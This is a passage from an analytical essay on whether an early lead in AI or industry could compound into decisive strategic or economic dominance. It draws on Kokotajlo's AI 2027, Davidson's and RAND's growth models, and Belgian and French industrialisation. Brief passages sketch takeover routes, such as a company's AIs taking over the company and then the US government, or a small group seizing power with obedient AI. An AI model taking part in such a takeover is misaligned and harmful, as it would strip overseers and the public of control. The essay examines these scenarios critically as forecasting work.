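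Slow leaks can therefore cancel the effect that Kokotajlo had overlooked, but only after the leader has had time to build up its hoard. When a reader of the review suggested that technology might speed up much more than leaking and spying, Kokotajlo agreed, but he did not know whether the difference would be big enough. He did say that a decisive strategic advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

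Followers also have to learn to use what they steal. One reader of the original essay observed that thirty years was plenty of time to understand a stolen machine, but that three years, or 0.3 years, might be too short to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as its makers can. Another reader expected automated testing to speed up this learning along with everything else.

Christiano's point about the small size of AI projects is the hardest for Kokotajlo to answer, because the 30-year figure comes from wars between great powers. In the review, Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the United States government from inside rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, all made more effective by AI. Usually, the company's own AIs would already have taken over the company. In the discussion of the original essay, he pointed to Hernán Cortés, who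 landed in Mexico with a tiny fraction of the region's people and wealth and ruled it three years later. Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so his victory is weak evidence for what a small group can do through better technology alone, but it does show that comparing budgets can be a poor way to predict who will win.

Kokotajlo's corrected model implies that leads shrink. This puzzled him because, as he reads history, sudden takeovers have happened many times and power has become steadily more concentrated.

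### How he has applied the idea since

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario for the next few years in which a short lead matters a great deal. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of other developers. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and by August DeepCent is only two months behind.

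Those two months contain more progress than the earlier six, so the lead has grown in research even though it has shrunk in time, as in the toy model. The scenario's "progress multiplier" is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms than it would without help from AI. OpenBrain's is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August 2027. Six months at 1.5 times the normal pace equal nine months of research without AI help, while two months at 10 to 25 times equal 20 to 50. This calculation is not in the scenario, and it leaves out the roughly half of AI progress that comes from more computing power.

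In the story, however, competitors share much less of the acceleration. OpenBrain keeps its best systems for its own researchers, so much of its extra speed comes from inside the company. In August DeepCent's multiplier is only 10 against OpenBrain's 25, mainly because it has less computing power, and the gap is "more likely to lengthen than shorten". American officials wonder whether a six-month lead might leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The story shows how the 2019 argument could still work if a leader's own AI did most of its research, but it can't show that this will happen.

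One of the scenario's authors later wrote that the race between companies had turned out closer than expected, but still thought it reasonable to expect that one of them would be a couple of months ahead within a few years.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model. Security staff at the AI companies had told him that Chinese spies had probably got in already. He said the companies could make theft harder, for instance by stopping researchers from talking to people outside their own teams, but mostly chose not to because it would slow them down against their rivals. This weakens his 2019 answer about the nineteenth century, which relied on one project being much easier to protect against leaks than a whole economy.

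He also expects governments to see a rival's AI-driven surge in research as a threat to their existence, as they would a hostile neighbour's nuclear weapons programme. The leading state might then have to keep its lead while others tried to stop it by force.

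## The view that a lead could compound into economic dominance

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asks whether the leading AI country could become dominant without weapons or spies, by growing until every other economy was tiny by comparison. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

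### How an early lead compounds

Countries now double their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects steady growth to end once AI can do physical as well as mental work. A country can already turn its output into more machines, but it can't manufacture workers. If it could, more output would buy more labour, and more labour would produce more output. He thinks this loop, together with the feedbacks economies already have, would cause *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises over time. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

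His graphs use the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. Output grows at a rate of *kY*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose that two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, don't trade, and don't copy each other's technology.

| *kt* | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Larger country's share |
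|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 99% |

If the larger country starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, *k* is 0.03 and the ratio reaches 11 after 30 years.

The smaller country still stays the same number of years behind. In both countries, one divided by output falls by *k* every year. It starts at 1 in the larger country and 2 in the smaller, so the smaller country reaches any given level of output 1/*k* years after the larger one. With *k* at 0.03, that is about 33 years.

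The equation gives infinite output when *kt* reaches 1, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument requires only a few fast doublings before growth reaches its limits. In his example, the leader starts with 50 per cent more output than the follower, which puts it 14 years ahead at a growth rate of 3 per cent. If output eventually doubles every two years and the lag is still 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the follower's output and more than 99 per cent of their combined output. Davidson finds it plausible that both AI labour and physical equipment could eventually double in a matter of weeks.

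How much growth this takes depends on the size of the initial lead. If the leader starts with *R*₀ times the follower's output and then grows *G*-fold, the equation implies a ratio of

$$R = 1 + (R_0 - 1)\,G$$

A leader that starts with twice the follower's output has to grow 98-fold before it produces 99 per cent of the total. A leader that starts only 2 per cent larger has to grow about 4,900-fold.

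### Why the leader needs half of world output

The equation assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output. But countries trade, and those that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so if everyone got the new technology at the same time, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

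He doubts that the United States could gain a majority share by bargaining with one country at a time. Walking away from a deal would shrink its own share, so it couldn't demand very favourable terms, and trade has not given it a majority in the past hundred years.

A group of allies might already have a majority. Davidson gives shares of about 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for the United Kingdom, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. These add up to 50.5 per cent, so the group would lose its majority if even Australia left. It would also start only about 2 per cent larger than everyone else combined. Under the equation, a group with that small a lead can still become dominant, but only if its economy can grow 4,900-fold, which is about twelve doublings.

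Alternatively, AI could raise one country's share of the world economy above half before other countries had access to it. The US economy would have to triple relative to the rest of the world's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 1:1. Davidson thinks this is plausible and cites Britain as evidence.

### Britain's share of world output

Davidson says that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. His footnote explains that he multiplies American GDP by eight and leaves everyone else's unchanged. He can't multiply the share itself, because eight times 25 per cent is 200 per cent. The ratio of American GDP to the rest of the world's goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 72 per cent of the total. The same calculation for China takes 1:4 to 8:4, or two-thirds.

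He multiplies the odds, which are a country's output divided by the output of all other countries. This is sensible because a small country's odds are nearly the same as its share of total output, and multiplying a large country's odds can't push its share past 100 per cent.

The dates are a bigger problem. Like Hanson, Davidson starts long before the Industrial Revolution. Another footnote shows that he measures Britain's rise from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. On Maddison's estimates, Britain's share in 1700 was already two and a half times its 1500 level. Among the years Maddison covers, it peaked at 9.0 per cent in 1870 and had slipped to 8.2 per cent by 1913. The table applies Davidson's method to several starting dates, always ending in 1870. Maddison gives no figure for 1750, so that row assumes steady growth between 1700 and 1820.

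| Start | Britain's share | Rise in its odds by 1870 | Same rise for the United States | Same rise for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.6 times | 74% | 68% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.3 times | 53% | 45% |
| 1750 | 3.7% | 2.6 times | 46% | 39% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8 times | 38% | 31% |

The United States only just passes the halfway mark if we start in 1700, and China doesn't reach it. Neither country reaches it if we start in 1750, which fits the usual dating of the Industrial Revolution much better. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, says Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation", so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the eightfold rise clearly owes much to the two centuries before 1700.

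Britain itself never came near half of world output. Goedele De Keersmaeker, using Maddison's figures, puts the entire British Empire at about 24 per cent in 1870, with half of that in India. On the same figures, the United States, a follower, gained much more than Britain did. Its share rose from 1.8 per cent in 1820 to 19 per cent in 1913, though its population was also growing and spreading across a continent during that time.

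AI could still produce a threefold rise, since it might well do more for its first owner than steam did for Britain. But the case for such a rise has to rest on what AI can do, because Britain's record from 1750 on is not enough to support it.

### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, are made in many stages across different countries, and American chipmakers would have to reinvent the machines made by the Dutch company ASML if they lost access to them. Davidson agrees that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. But even if it cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, he argues, a United States that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half, and could then outgrow the rest of the world.

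The leader might not have to accept that loss. With such a strong bargaining position, it could insist on trade deals that kept it on course to dominate, or it could gradually reduce its dependence on others. If its output were doubling every year, or every week, any loss would be brief.

The conclusion depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. Suppose the United States has 60 per cent of world output, and a break in trade cuts its output by two-thirds but the rest of the world's by only half. Each side would then produce 20 per cent of the original world total, and the United States would no longer have a majority. It could easily lose a larger share of its output than the rest of the world, since it would be one country replacing the products of many.

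### Copying

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that others can copy what the leader had to discover for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to build just by announcing the model, with a graph of how its performance rose as it did more computing per answer. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output. He also sees no realistic way to stop another country from getting hold of a chip or a robot and taking it apart.

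A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block sales that made its own country richer. Davidson argues that each sale benefits the American company and its foreign customer, but also teaches the customer's country something about how to make the product. The seller has no reason to care about this, and the government has one only if it cares more about its share of world output than about how rich the country is. Many Americans would also dislike a policy that made everyone poorer and shut out other democracies.

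The location of factories makes the problem worse. An AI company would have plenty of mental labour to sell, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI systems to tell German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Those robots and the next generation would be in Germany, and the German government could tax the whole business. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

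Kokotajlo disagreed, repeating that copying would not speed up along with invention. By the time human engineers elsewhere had worked out how the leader's products were made, the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but doesn't expect other countries to have it in time. He thinks that even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. As for the German factories, he pointed out that Europeans built mines, plantations and railways all over Africa and India, and that this did not change which side came out ahead.

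By the end, Davidson and Kokotajlo differed mainly over how quickly factories and robots could multiply. Davidson thinks that improvements in software alone will eventually run out, after which other countries will get roughly equal AI. If industrial growth still has many years to go at that point, they may have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world's useful equipment by then.

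Davidson leaves the question open. He sees two likely ways a country might make the effort needed to block copying. A small group could seize power with the help of obedient AI systems and then control what the country sells. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He considers this second route the most likely.

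### Allies who might be next

Members of a winning coalition might also turn on one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first coalition.

He has several replies. People stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. AI might help allies make promises they can't break later. The two he finds most convincing are that a shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government can stop its own regions or companies from breaking away. The last reply doesn't apply to a coalition of separate countries, though, and the group that has a majority today is a coalition.

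### Space, companies and nuclear weapons

Growth on Earth will stop at some point, and Davidson expects others to catch up once the leader has no new technology left to discover. The leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space while it was still ahead. Most of the sun's energy is available only there, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system would keep that share even after everyone had the same technology. It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of output could claim nearly everything, since its rivals would try to stop it.

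Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. He considers this unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical equipment than everyone else combined. He puts the world's stock of productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company could buy $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up, its equipment would have to double every month, which would give it $512 trillion. But he estimates that equipment would take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. He later thought the company's chances were somewhat better, because its AI would improve further before a rival caught up.

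Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that none of this would amount to a decisive strategic advantage as long as nuclear deterrence lasts. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this.

### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

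Davidson's equation has no term for copying, although copying is his biggest worry. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, includes copying in its model. The title refers to a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy the follower adopts can restore the balance. It describes an economic capacity to dominate, which a leader might have without wanting to use it.

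The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and AI that can replace human workers completely. It tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of it their economies use) and hardware (the chips and data centres that run it). Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the blocs are equal. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead in all three.

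Once the head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap *x* and the deployment gap *z* change at the rates

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A negative *λ* means a gap shrinks by itself, as it does when the follower copies the leader. If *λₓ* were −0.14 and nothing else affected technology, the gap would halve every five years. The other two terms favour the leader. *β* is how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and *ρ* is how much AI use spreads as the AI improves.

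When both *λ*s are negative, the gaps close if *λₓλ_z* is greater than *βρ* and widen if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both *λ*s are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The products are 0.0625 and 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, both *λ*s are −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9. The products are 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead grows even though the technology itself leaks quickly. Sytsma calls this loop a *development flywheel*.

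*λₓ* can also be positive, which means that better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. The gaps then widen whatever the other values are. AI already does some AI research, but this alone doesn't make *λₓ* positive, because followers' AI does too.

A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel, because a bloc learns nothing from AI that it has no chips to run. But a richer leader can also buy more chips. If hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows without self-improving AI when

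$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

where *μ* is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware and *λ_h* is how fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself. Take *λₓ* and *λ_h* at −0.2 and *β* at 0.9. If *μ* is 0.01, the left side is 0.009 and the right side 0.038, so the gap closes. If *μ* is 0.1, they are 0.09 and 0.02, and it widens. Sytsma treats a *μ* of 0.1 as equivalent to a wartime mobilization, with about a tenth of GDP going into AI infrastructure every year. He puts today's level at a few tenths of a per cent.

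### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 sets of values, chosen at random from ranges he considered possible. He used 500 sets for each of the eight combinations of four head starts and two investment speeds. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
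|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

For a hundredfold gap to open in 20 years between blocs that start out equal, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. Britain's industrial output per person in 1860 was only about four times Germany's.

In about another 20 per cent of runs, the gaps closed. In the rest, they were still widening after 20 years but had not reached a hundredfold, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gaps closed.

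Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had self-improving AI. In another 80, the leader reached the gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two, the flywheel alone was enough. A summary of the research, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest cases took about three years.

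### How the assumed ranges produce these results

The share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 40 to 60 per cent, is a poor guide to how likely such a gap is, because it depends largely on the ranges Sytsma chose. He draws *λₓ* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so self-improving AI is built into about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs from the start, and the gap has to widen in all of those.

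The gap reached a hundredfold in roughly 78 per cent of his runs with self-improving AI, and in only about 5 per cent of the rest. The overall figure of 51 per cent is an average of the two, weighted by how much of the range lies above zero. If a quarter of the runs had assumed self-improving AI, and those two rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 24 per cent.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53. Studies of past AI progress give some support for the half, but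 he chose the quarter for simplicity, and halving it would halve the answer. The result also doesn't match the definition of *λₓ*, because it is the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas *λₓ* is that speed divided by the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The ranges for *β* and *ρ* also favour the leader. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says he has no evidence to narrow them. Even when *λₓ* is negative, about 86 per cent of values drawn independently from his ranges meet the condition for a flywheel. He describes the region where a flywheel dominates as narrow, but it is narrow mostly because hardware runs short before the flywheel gets far.

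The model also doesn't let copying become easier as the follower falls further behind, though catch-up growth often seems to work this way. Sytsma notes that adding this effect would make widening gaps less common, and that many of the gaps that still opened would level off at a very large but finite size. He leaves out alliances, other countries and AI systems that nobody can control. He presents the results as an account of how the feedbacks behave, not as a forecast of income gaps.

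### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips and other hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI, so that the leader learns less from its use. The table covers runs in which the gap would otherwise have reached a hundredfold, and shows how often each policy kept it below that level for the rest of the 20 years.

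| Policy | Strength | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI does not improve itself, a determined follower can usually avoid the worst outcome even at this late stage, although that column covers only about 80 runs. Against self-improving AI, strong denial mostly just delays that outcome, by a little over a year. Acting earlier helps but still prevents a hundredfold gap only about a quarter of the time.

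These figures also depend on how strong a policy Sytsma allowed. Strong denial lowers *λₓ* by 0.06, and *λₓ* can be as high as 0.50, so in most of the runs with self-improving AI, *λₓ* stays positive and the gap keeps widening. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would look much better. But the follower can cut off the leader's hardware only if the leader depends on the follower for something. Today's best-known chip controls work the other way round, with the United States and its allies restricting what China can buy.

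### Britain in the terms of the model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* attributes the loss of Britain's lead, despite active efforts to prevent it, to underlying forces that favoured convergence. Bairoch's index of industrial output per person gives a rough idea of how strong those forces were. Between 1860 and 1913, the logarithmic gap with Britain, the measure Sytsma uses for income, shrank at a rate that would halve it every 23 years for Germany, 33 for Belgium and 66 for France.

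The gap therefore shrank by only about 1 to 3 per cent a year, after allowing for whatever advantages Britain's size and experience still gave it. Sytsma's central assumption is that a technology gap shrinks by roughly 15 per cent a year before any feedback. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because his covers technology alone and Britain's covers whole industrial economies. But Britain's lead over its neighbours shrank slowly enough that fairly modest extra feedback in its favour could have preserved it.

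## How quickly Belgium and France followed

Belgium and France are a good test of how long an industrial lead can last because both were close to Britain, had skilled weavers and metalworkers, and could learn about most British inventions within a few years. If even they needed decades to catch up, a lead can last long enough to matter. Belgium became the first industrial country on the Continent. France tried several of the new machines earlier than Belgium but took much longer to use them widely.

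### Belgium, from copied mules to state railways

France ruled what is now Belgium from 1795 to 1814, and the Netherlands ruled it from 1815 until it became independent in 1830. Mechanized cotton spinning arrived under the French. Lieven Bauwens had worked in British mills as a boy, where he copied the design of Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spins many threads at once. A podcast episode, Industrial Revolutions' *Industry on the Post-Napoleonic Continent*, dates his first mill to 1792. That is probably several years too early, because Ghent, the centre of the trade, had only 227 cotton spinners in 1802. By 1808 it had more than 2,000. British spinners had used the mule since the late 1770s, so Ghent was 20 to 25 years behind.

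War helped the new mills by keeping British goods out. When peace came in 1815, the mills lost their French customers, and the industry languished until the Dutch government reserved its colonial markets for domestic producers in the mid-1820s.

The delay was shorter in wool. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, built machines for carding and spinning wool at Verviers in 1799, and an old encyclopedia entry, *William Cockerill*, calls them the first on the Continent. British woollen manufacturers had widely adopted machine spinning only in the 1790s. In 1807 Cockerill opened a large machine works in Liège, so manufacturers could buy machines locally.

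His son John went into iron. In 1817 he bought a former bishops' palace at Seraing from William I, the Dutch king, who also became a joint owner of the works. Seraing was then a village of 2,000 people, according to Focus on Belgium's *Bicentennial of John Cockerill in Seraing*. Grace's Guide, a reference site on industrial history, says that Cockerill added a machine factory in 1819 and built a coke-fired blast furnace between 1823 and 1826. By 1840 the works had 16 steam engines and 3,000 employees. Kaiser's *Puddling Europe* recounts that the Cockerills also brought in puddling, the British method of refining iron with coal.

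Other ironmasters soon built similar works around Liège and Charleroi. In *Foreign Trade-Transfer-Adaptation* (2002), the economic historian Rainer Fremdling calls Wallonia, the southern half of Belgium, the only continental region to follow the British model successfully before the railways. Its ore and coal lay close together, as in Britain. Customers were nearby, and the high costs of the older charcoal ironworks made them easier to undercut. Transport costs and moderate duties partly protected the region from British iron, and the government ran an ambitious programme of industrial development.

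The new Belgian state then built railways. It ordered its first five locomotives from Robert Stephenson's company in England. Cockerill built the sixth, *Le Belge*, under licence and delivered it in December 1835, according to Wikipedia's *Le Belge (locomotive)*. Exports and the state's demand for rails kept the coal-based ironworks growing. By 1850 Belgium had more railway per square kilometre than any other country, as The Brussels Times reports in *How 200 years of industry shaped Belgium's identity*.

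Banks and joint-stock companies supplied much of the money. William I founded the Société Générale in 1822 to promote national development, and John Cockerill helped found the Banque de Belgique in 1835. Investors pooled their savings to open coal mines. The number of steam engines in Belgium doubled in the 1830s and more than tripled in the 1840s, to 2,300.

The table compares dates for the main technologies. The entry for Bessemer steel, an early method of making steel in bulk, relies on *200 years of history*, the John Cockerill company's own account.

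| Technology | Britain | Belgium | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mule | Late 1770s | By 1802 | 20 to 25 |
| Machine-spun wool | 1790s (wide use) | 1799 | Under 10 |
| Coke-smelted iron | 1709 | 1826 | 117 |
| Puddled iron | 1784 | Mid-1820s | About 40 |
| Wet-spun flax | Late 1820s | Late 1830s | About 10 |
| Locomotive (Stephenson's *Rocket* and *Le Belge*) | 1829 | 1835 | 6 |
| Bessemer steel | 1856 | 1863 | 7 |

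The delays mostly get shorter as the inventions get newer, partly because the older inventions needed a lot of work before anyone could use them widely. British ironmasters spent half a century improving coke smelting before most of them wanted it, and the Belgians took it up in the 1820s along with puddling and rolling. Belgium had also become better at copying. Once it had machine works, engineers and banks, a new British technology could arrive in less than ten years.

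By the late 1860s, Belgium's net exports of bar iron and rails equalled 38 per cent of its wrought-iron output, and its ironmasters had begun to sell in Britain. It took them about forty years from Seraing's first coke furnace to compete there.

### France's early start

France had many of the same machines sooner. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine with a row of spindles, in the mid-1760s. John Holker, an English exile working for the French government, obtained one in 1771 and had it copied in Normandy. The Périer brothers made Watt's steam engine in Paris with his approval. In 1776 William Wilkinson, from a family of English ironmasters, won a contract to help set up British-style iron casting with coke at Le Creusot.

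The French cotton industry was large enough to use British machines. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, reports that France imported 11 million pounds of raw cotton in 1786, against Britain's 18 million. But France had only about 900 jennies in 1790, nearly all of them in state-aided factories, whereas Britain had about 20,000 in 1788. Relative to its cotton imports, Britain had roughly 14 times as many jennies as France. The cannons made at Le Creusot between 1788 and 1793 were too brittle, and the business had collapsed by 1814.

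The French Revolution and the wars that followed made matters worse. From 1792 to 1815, the wars cut continental merchants off from many overseas markets, while British merchants gained customers and experience. Further revolutions in 1830 and 1848 made French investors nervous, and many preferred to invest abroad, including in Belgium. But the jenny had already failed to spread by 1790, before the wars began. Belgium was also part of France for most of the wars, and its cotton industry grew quickly during them.

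After the peace, France tried to develop its iron industry behind a tariff. In 1814 the government set a duty high enough to protect French ironmasters from Swedish bar iron, but British iron made with coal was cheaper still. In 1822 the government raised the duty enough to double the price of British bar iron in the Channel ports. Britain's share of French bar-iron imports fell from 79 per cent in 1821 to 7 per cent in 1827.

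Investors responded by building large British-style ironworks on the coalfields of the Loire and the Massif Central. These works did not succeed commercially until well into the 1830s. They had to bring in ore from far away and send their iron a long way to customers, who could buy better iron from the traditional works. Demand for rails eventually made them profitable. Le Creusot also did well after the Schneider brothers took over in 1836, using the same local raw materials as its failed predecessor.

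The traditional ironmasters adopted only the part of the British system that suited them. Many in the Champagne region kept smelting with charcoal but refined the iron in coal-fired puddling furnaces. The result was as good as the old charcoal iron and much cheaper.

### First use and wide use

A country can have a technology for decades before most of its producers use it. Coke-smelted iron is a good example, because Fremdling gives yearly output for both Belgium and France. The next table compares his figures with the English and Welsh dates from Broadberry and colleagues. The French figures include furnaces that burned a mixture of coke and charcoal, so they slightly overstate France's use of coke.

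| Stage | England and Wales | Belgium | France | Belgian delay | French delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1709 | 1826 | 1780s | 117 years | About 75 years |
| 20% of pig iron | 1755 | 1830 | 1840 | 75 years | 85 years |
| 90% of pig iron | 1790 | 1849 | 1869 | 59 years | 79 years |

France first used coke about forty years before Belgium but reached 90 per cent twenty years after Belgium did, so the dates of first use alone would wrongly suggest that France was the faster follower.

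Belgium and France went through the main part of the change, from 20 to 90 per cent, faster than Britain had. It took 19 years in Belgium and 29 in France, compared with 35 in England and Wales. Most of the two countries' delay had built up before the change got going.

Production by the old methods could also keep growing after the new ones arrived. French output of charcoal iron nearly doubled between 1824 and 1856, even as coke took a larger share of the market. Puddling spread sooner than coke. By 1837 French ironmasters were making more than half of their bar iron with coal, but they did not make half of their pig iron with coke until 1853.

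Which delay matters depends on where the leader's advantage comes from. A country that is the only one able to make something starts to lose its advantage as soon as a follower has one working factory. But a single factory, like the one at Le Creusot, makes little difference if the leader's advantage comes from using the technology throughout its economy. The lags in industrial output per person, such as France's 47 years in 1860, mostly reflect how widely the technology was used.

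### Why known machines did not always pay

The historian David Landes thought the hard part was inventing coke smelting, the spinning mule and the steam engine. He expected other countries to adopt them almost automatically because they were so much better than what came before. He blamed their delay in doing so largely on continental businessmen. Fremdling replies that Landes confused technical superiority with economic superiority, since a technically better machine can still lose money for its owner.

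British inventors designed machines for a country with high wages and cheap coal, where it made sense to spend more on equipment and fuel to save labour. Allen tries to show this with the jenny. He supposes that a woman in the late 1780s spins part-time, the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and that a 24-spindle jenny triples her hourly output. She could then make the same amount of yarn in 33 days, saving 67 days' work. He also assumes that the jenny lasts ten years and that repairs cost a tenth of its price each year.

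| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Daily wage | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of labour saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Repairs each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Years to recover the price | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Annual return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments returned about 15 per cent, so on these figures the jenny was a good investment in England and a poor one in France. The inputs are rough, because Allen had no price for a jenny this small and used half the price of a larger one. He also based the jenny's lifespan and repair costs on those of a hand-operated spinning machine used in India in the 1950s.

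A bigger problem is that the spinner in Allen's example buys a jenny and then leaves it idle for most of the time she used to spend spinning. Allen says that spinners bought jennies to produce and earn more. If she instead still works 100 days and sells three times as much yarn at the old rate, her extra output is worth 200 days' wages a year. In France that is 1,800 sous, or 1,520 after repairs, so she recovers the price of the jenny in under two years. The annual return is about 54 per cent. It would still be about 18 per cent if jennies became so common that the rate for spinning fell by half.

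So the jenny could well have been profitable in France, and low wages alone do not explain why cottage spinners ignored it. The purchase price may have been an obstacle regardless of the return. A Frenchwoman who spun for 100 days a year would have needed about three years' earnings to buy a jenny, compared with 16 months' for an Englishwoman. Lack of credit is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but Landes could still be partly right.

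The evidence against Landes is stronger for iron. French investors copied the British system in the 1820s, with a tariff to protect them, and struggled for more than a decade. The ironmasters who kept their charcoal furnaces and added puddling did better. French experts also knew what Britain was doing. The metallurgist Gabriel Jars toured British ironworks in the 1760s and praised their casting, but he did not believe that coke pig iron would make good wrought iron. That was reasonable at the time, since Cort did not patent puddling until 1784.

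Coal also helps explain why Belgium moved faster. In 1860 Belgium mined 9.6 million tonnes, while France, a much larger country, mined 8.3 million.

Broadberry and colleagues explain how a machine that is unprofitable abroad can later become profitable there. As British producers gained experience with their methods, they learned to use less of everything, including equipment. In a made-up example, the old method takes 10 days' labour and 1 shilling's worth of machinery to make a batch of cloth, while the new method takes 4 days' labour and 5 shillings' worth of machinery.

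| | Labour at 2 shillings a day | Labour at half a shilling a day |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 21 shillings | 6 shillings |
| New method | 13 shillings | 7 shillings |
| New method, using 15% less of everything | 11.05 shillings | 5.95 shillings |

The high-wage country switches to the new method at once. The low-wage country switches after the method has improved by about 15 per cent, without anyone there becoming more enterprising or learning a secret.

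The follower's wait depends on how fast the leader improves the method. It is about 15 years if the method improves by 1 per cent a year, and about a year and a half at 10 per cent. This kind of delay would therefore shrink as AI development sped up, unlike the delays in spying and copying that worry Kokotajlo. The wait is longer if the old method also improves, as charcoal smelting did between the 1820s and the 1850s.

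### Was France backward?

Patrick O'Brien and Caglar Keyder argued in 1978 that France had taken a different path to the twentieth century and had not simply failed to follow Britain's. Their estimates of high output per worker in French industry are one reason to take this seriously. What France made is another. Around 1870, according to Broadberry and colleagues, France and the United Kingdom had these shares of European output:

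| Industry | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles and clothing | 24% | 29% |
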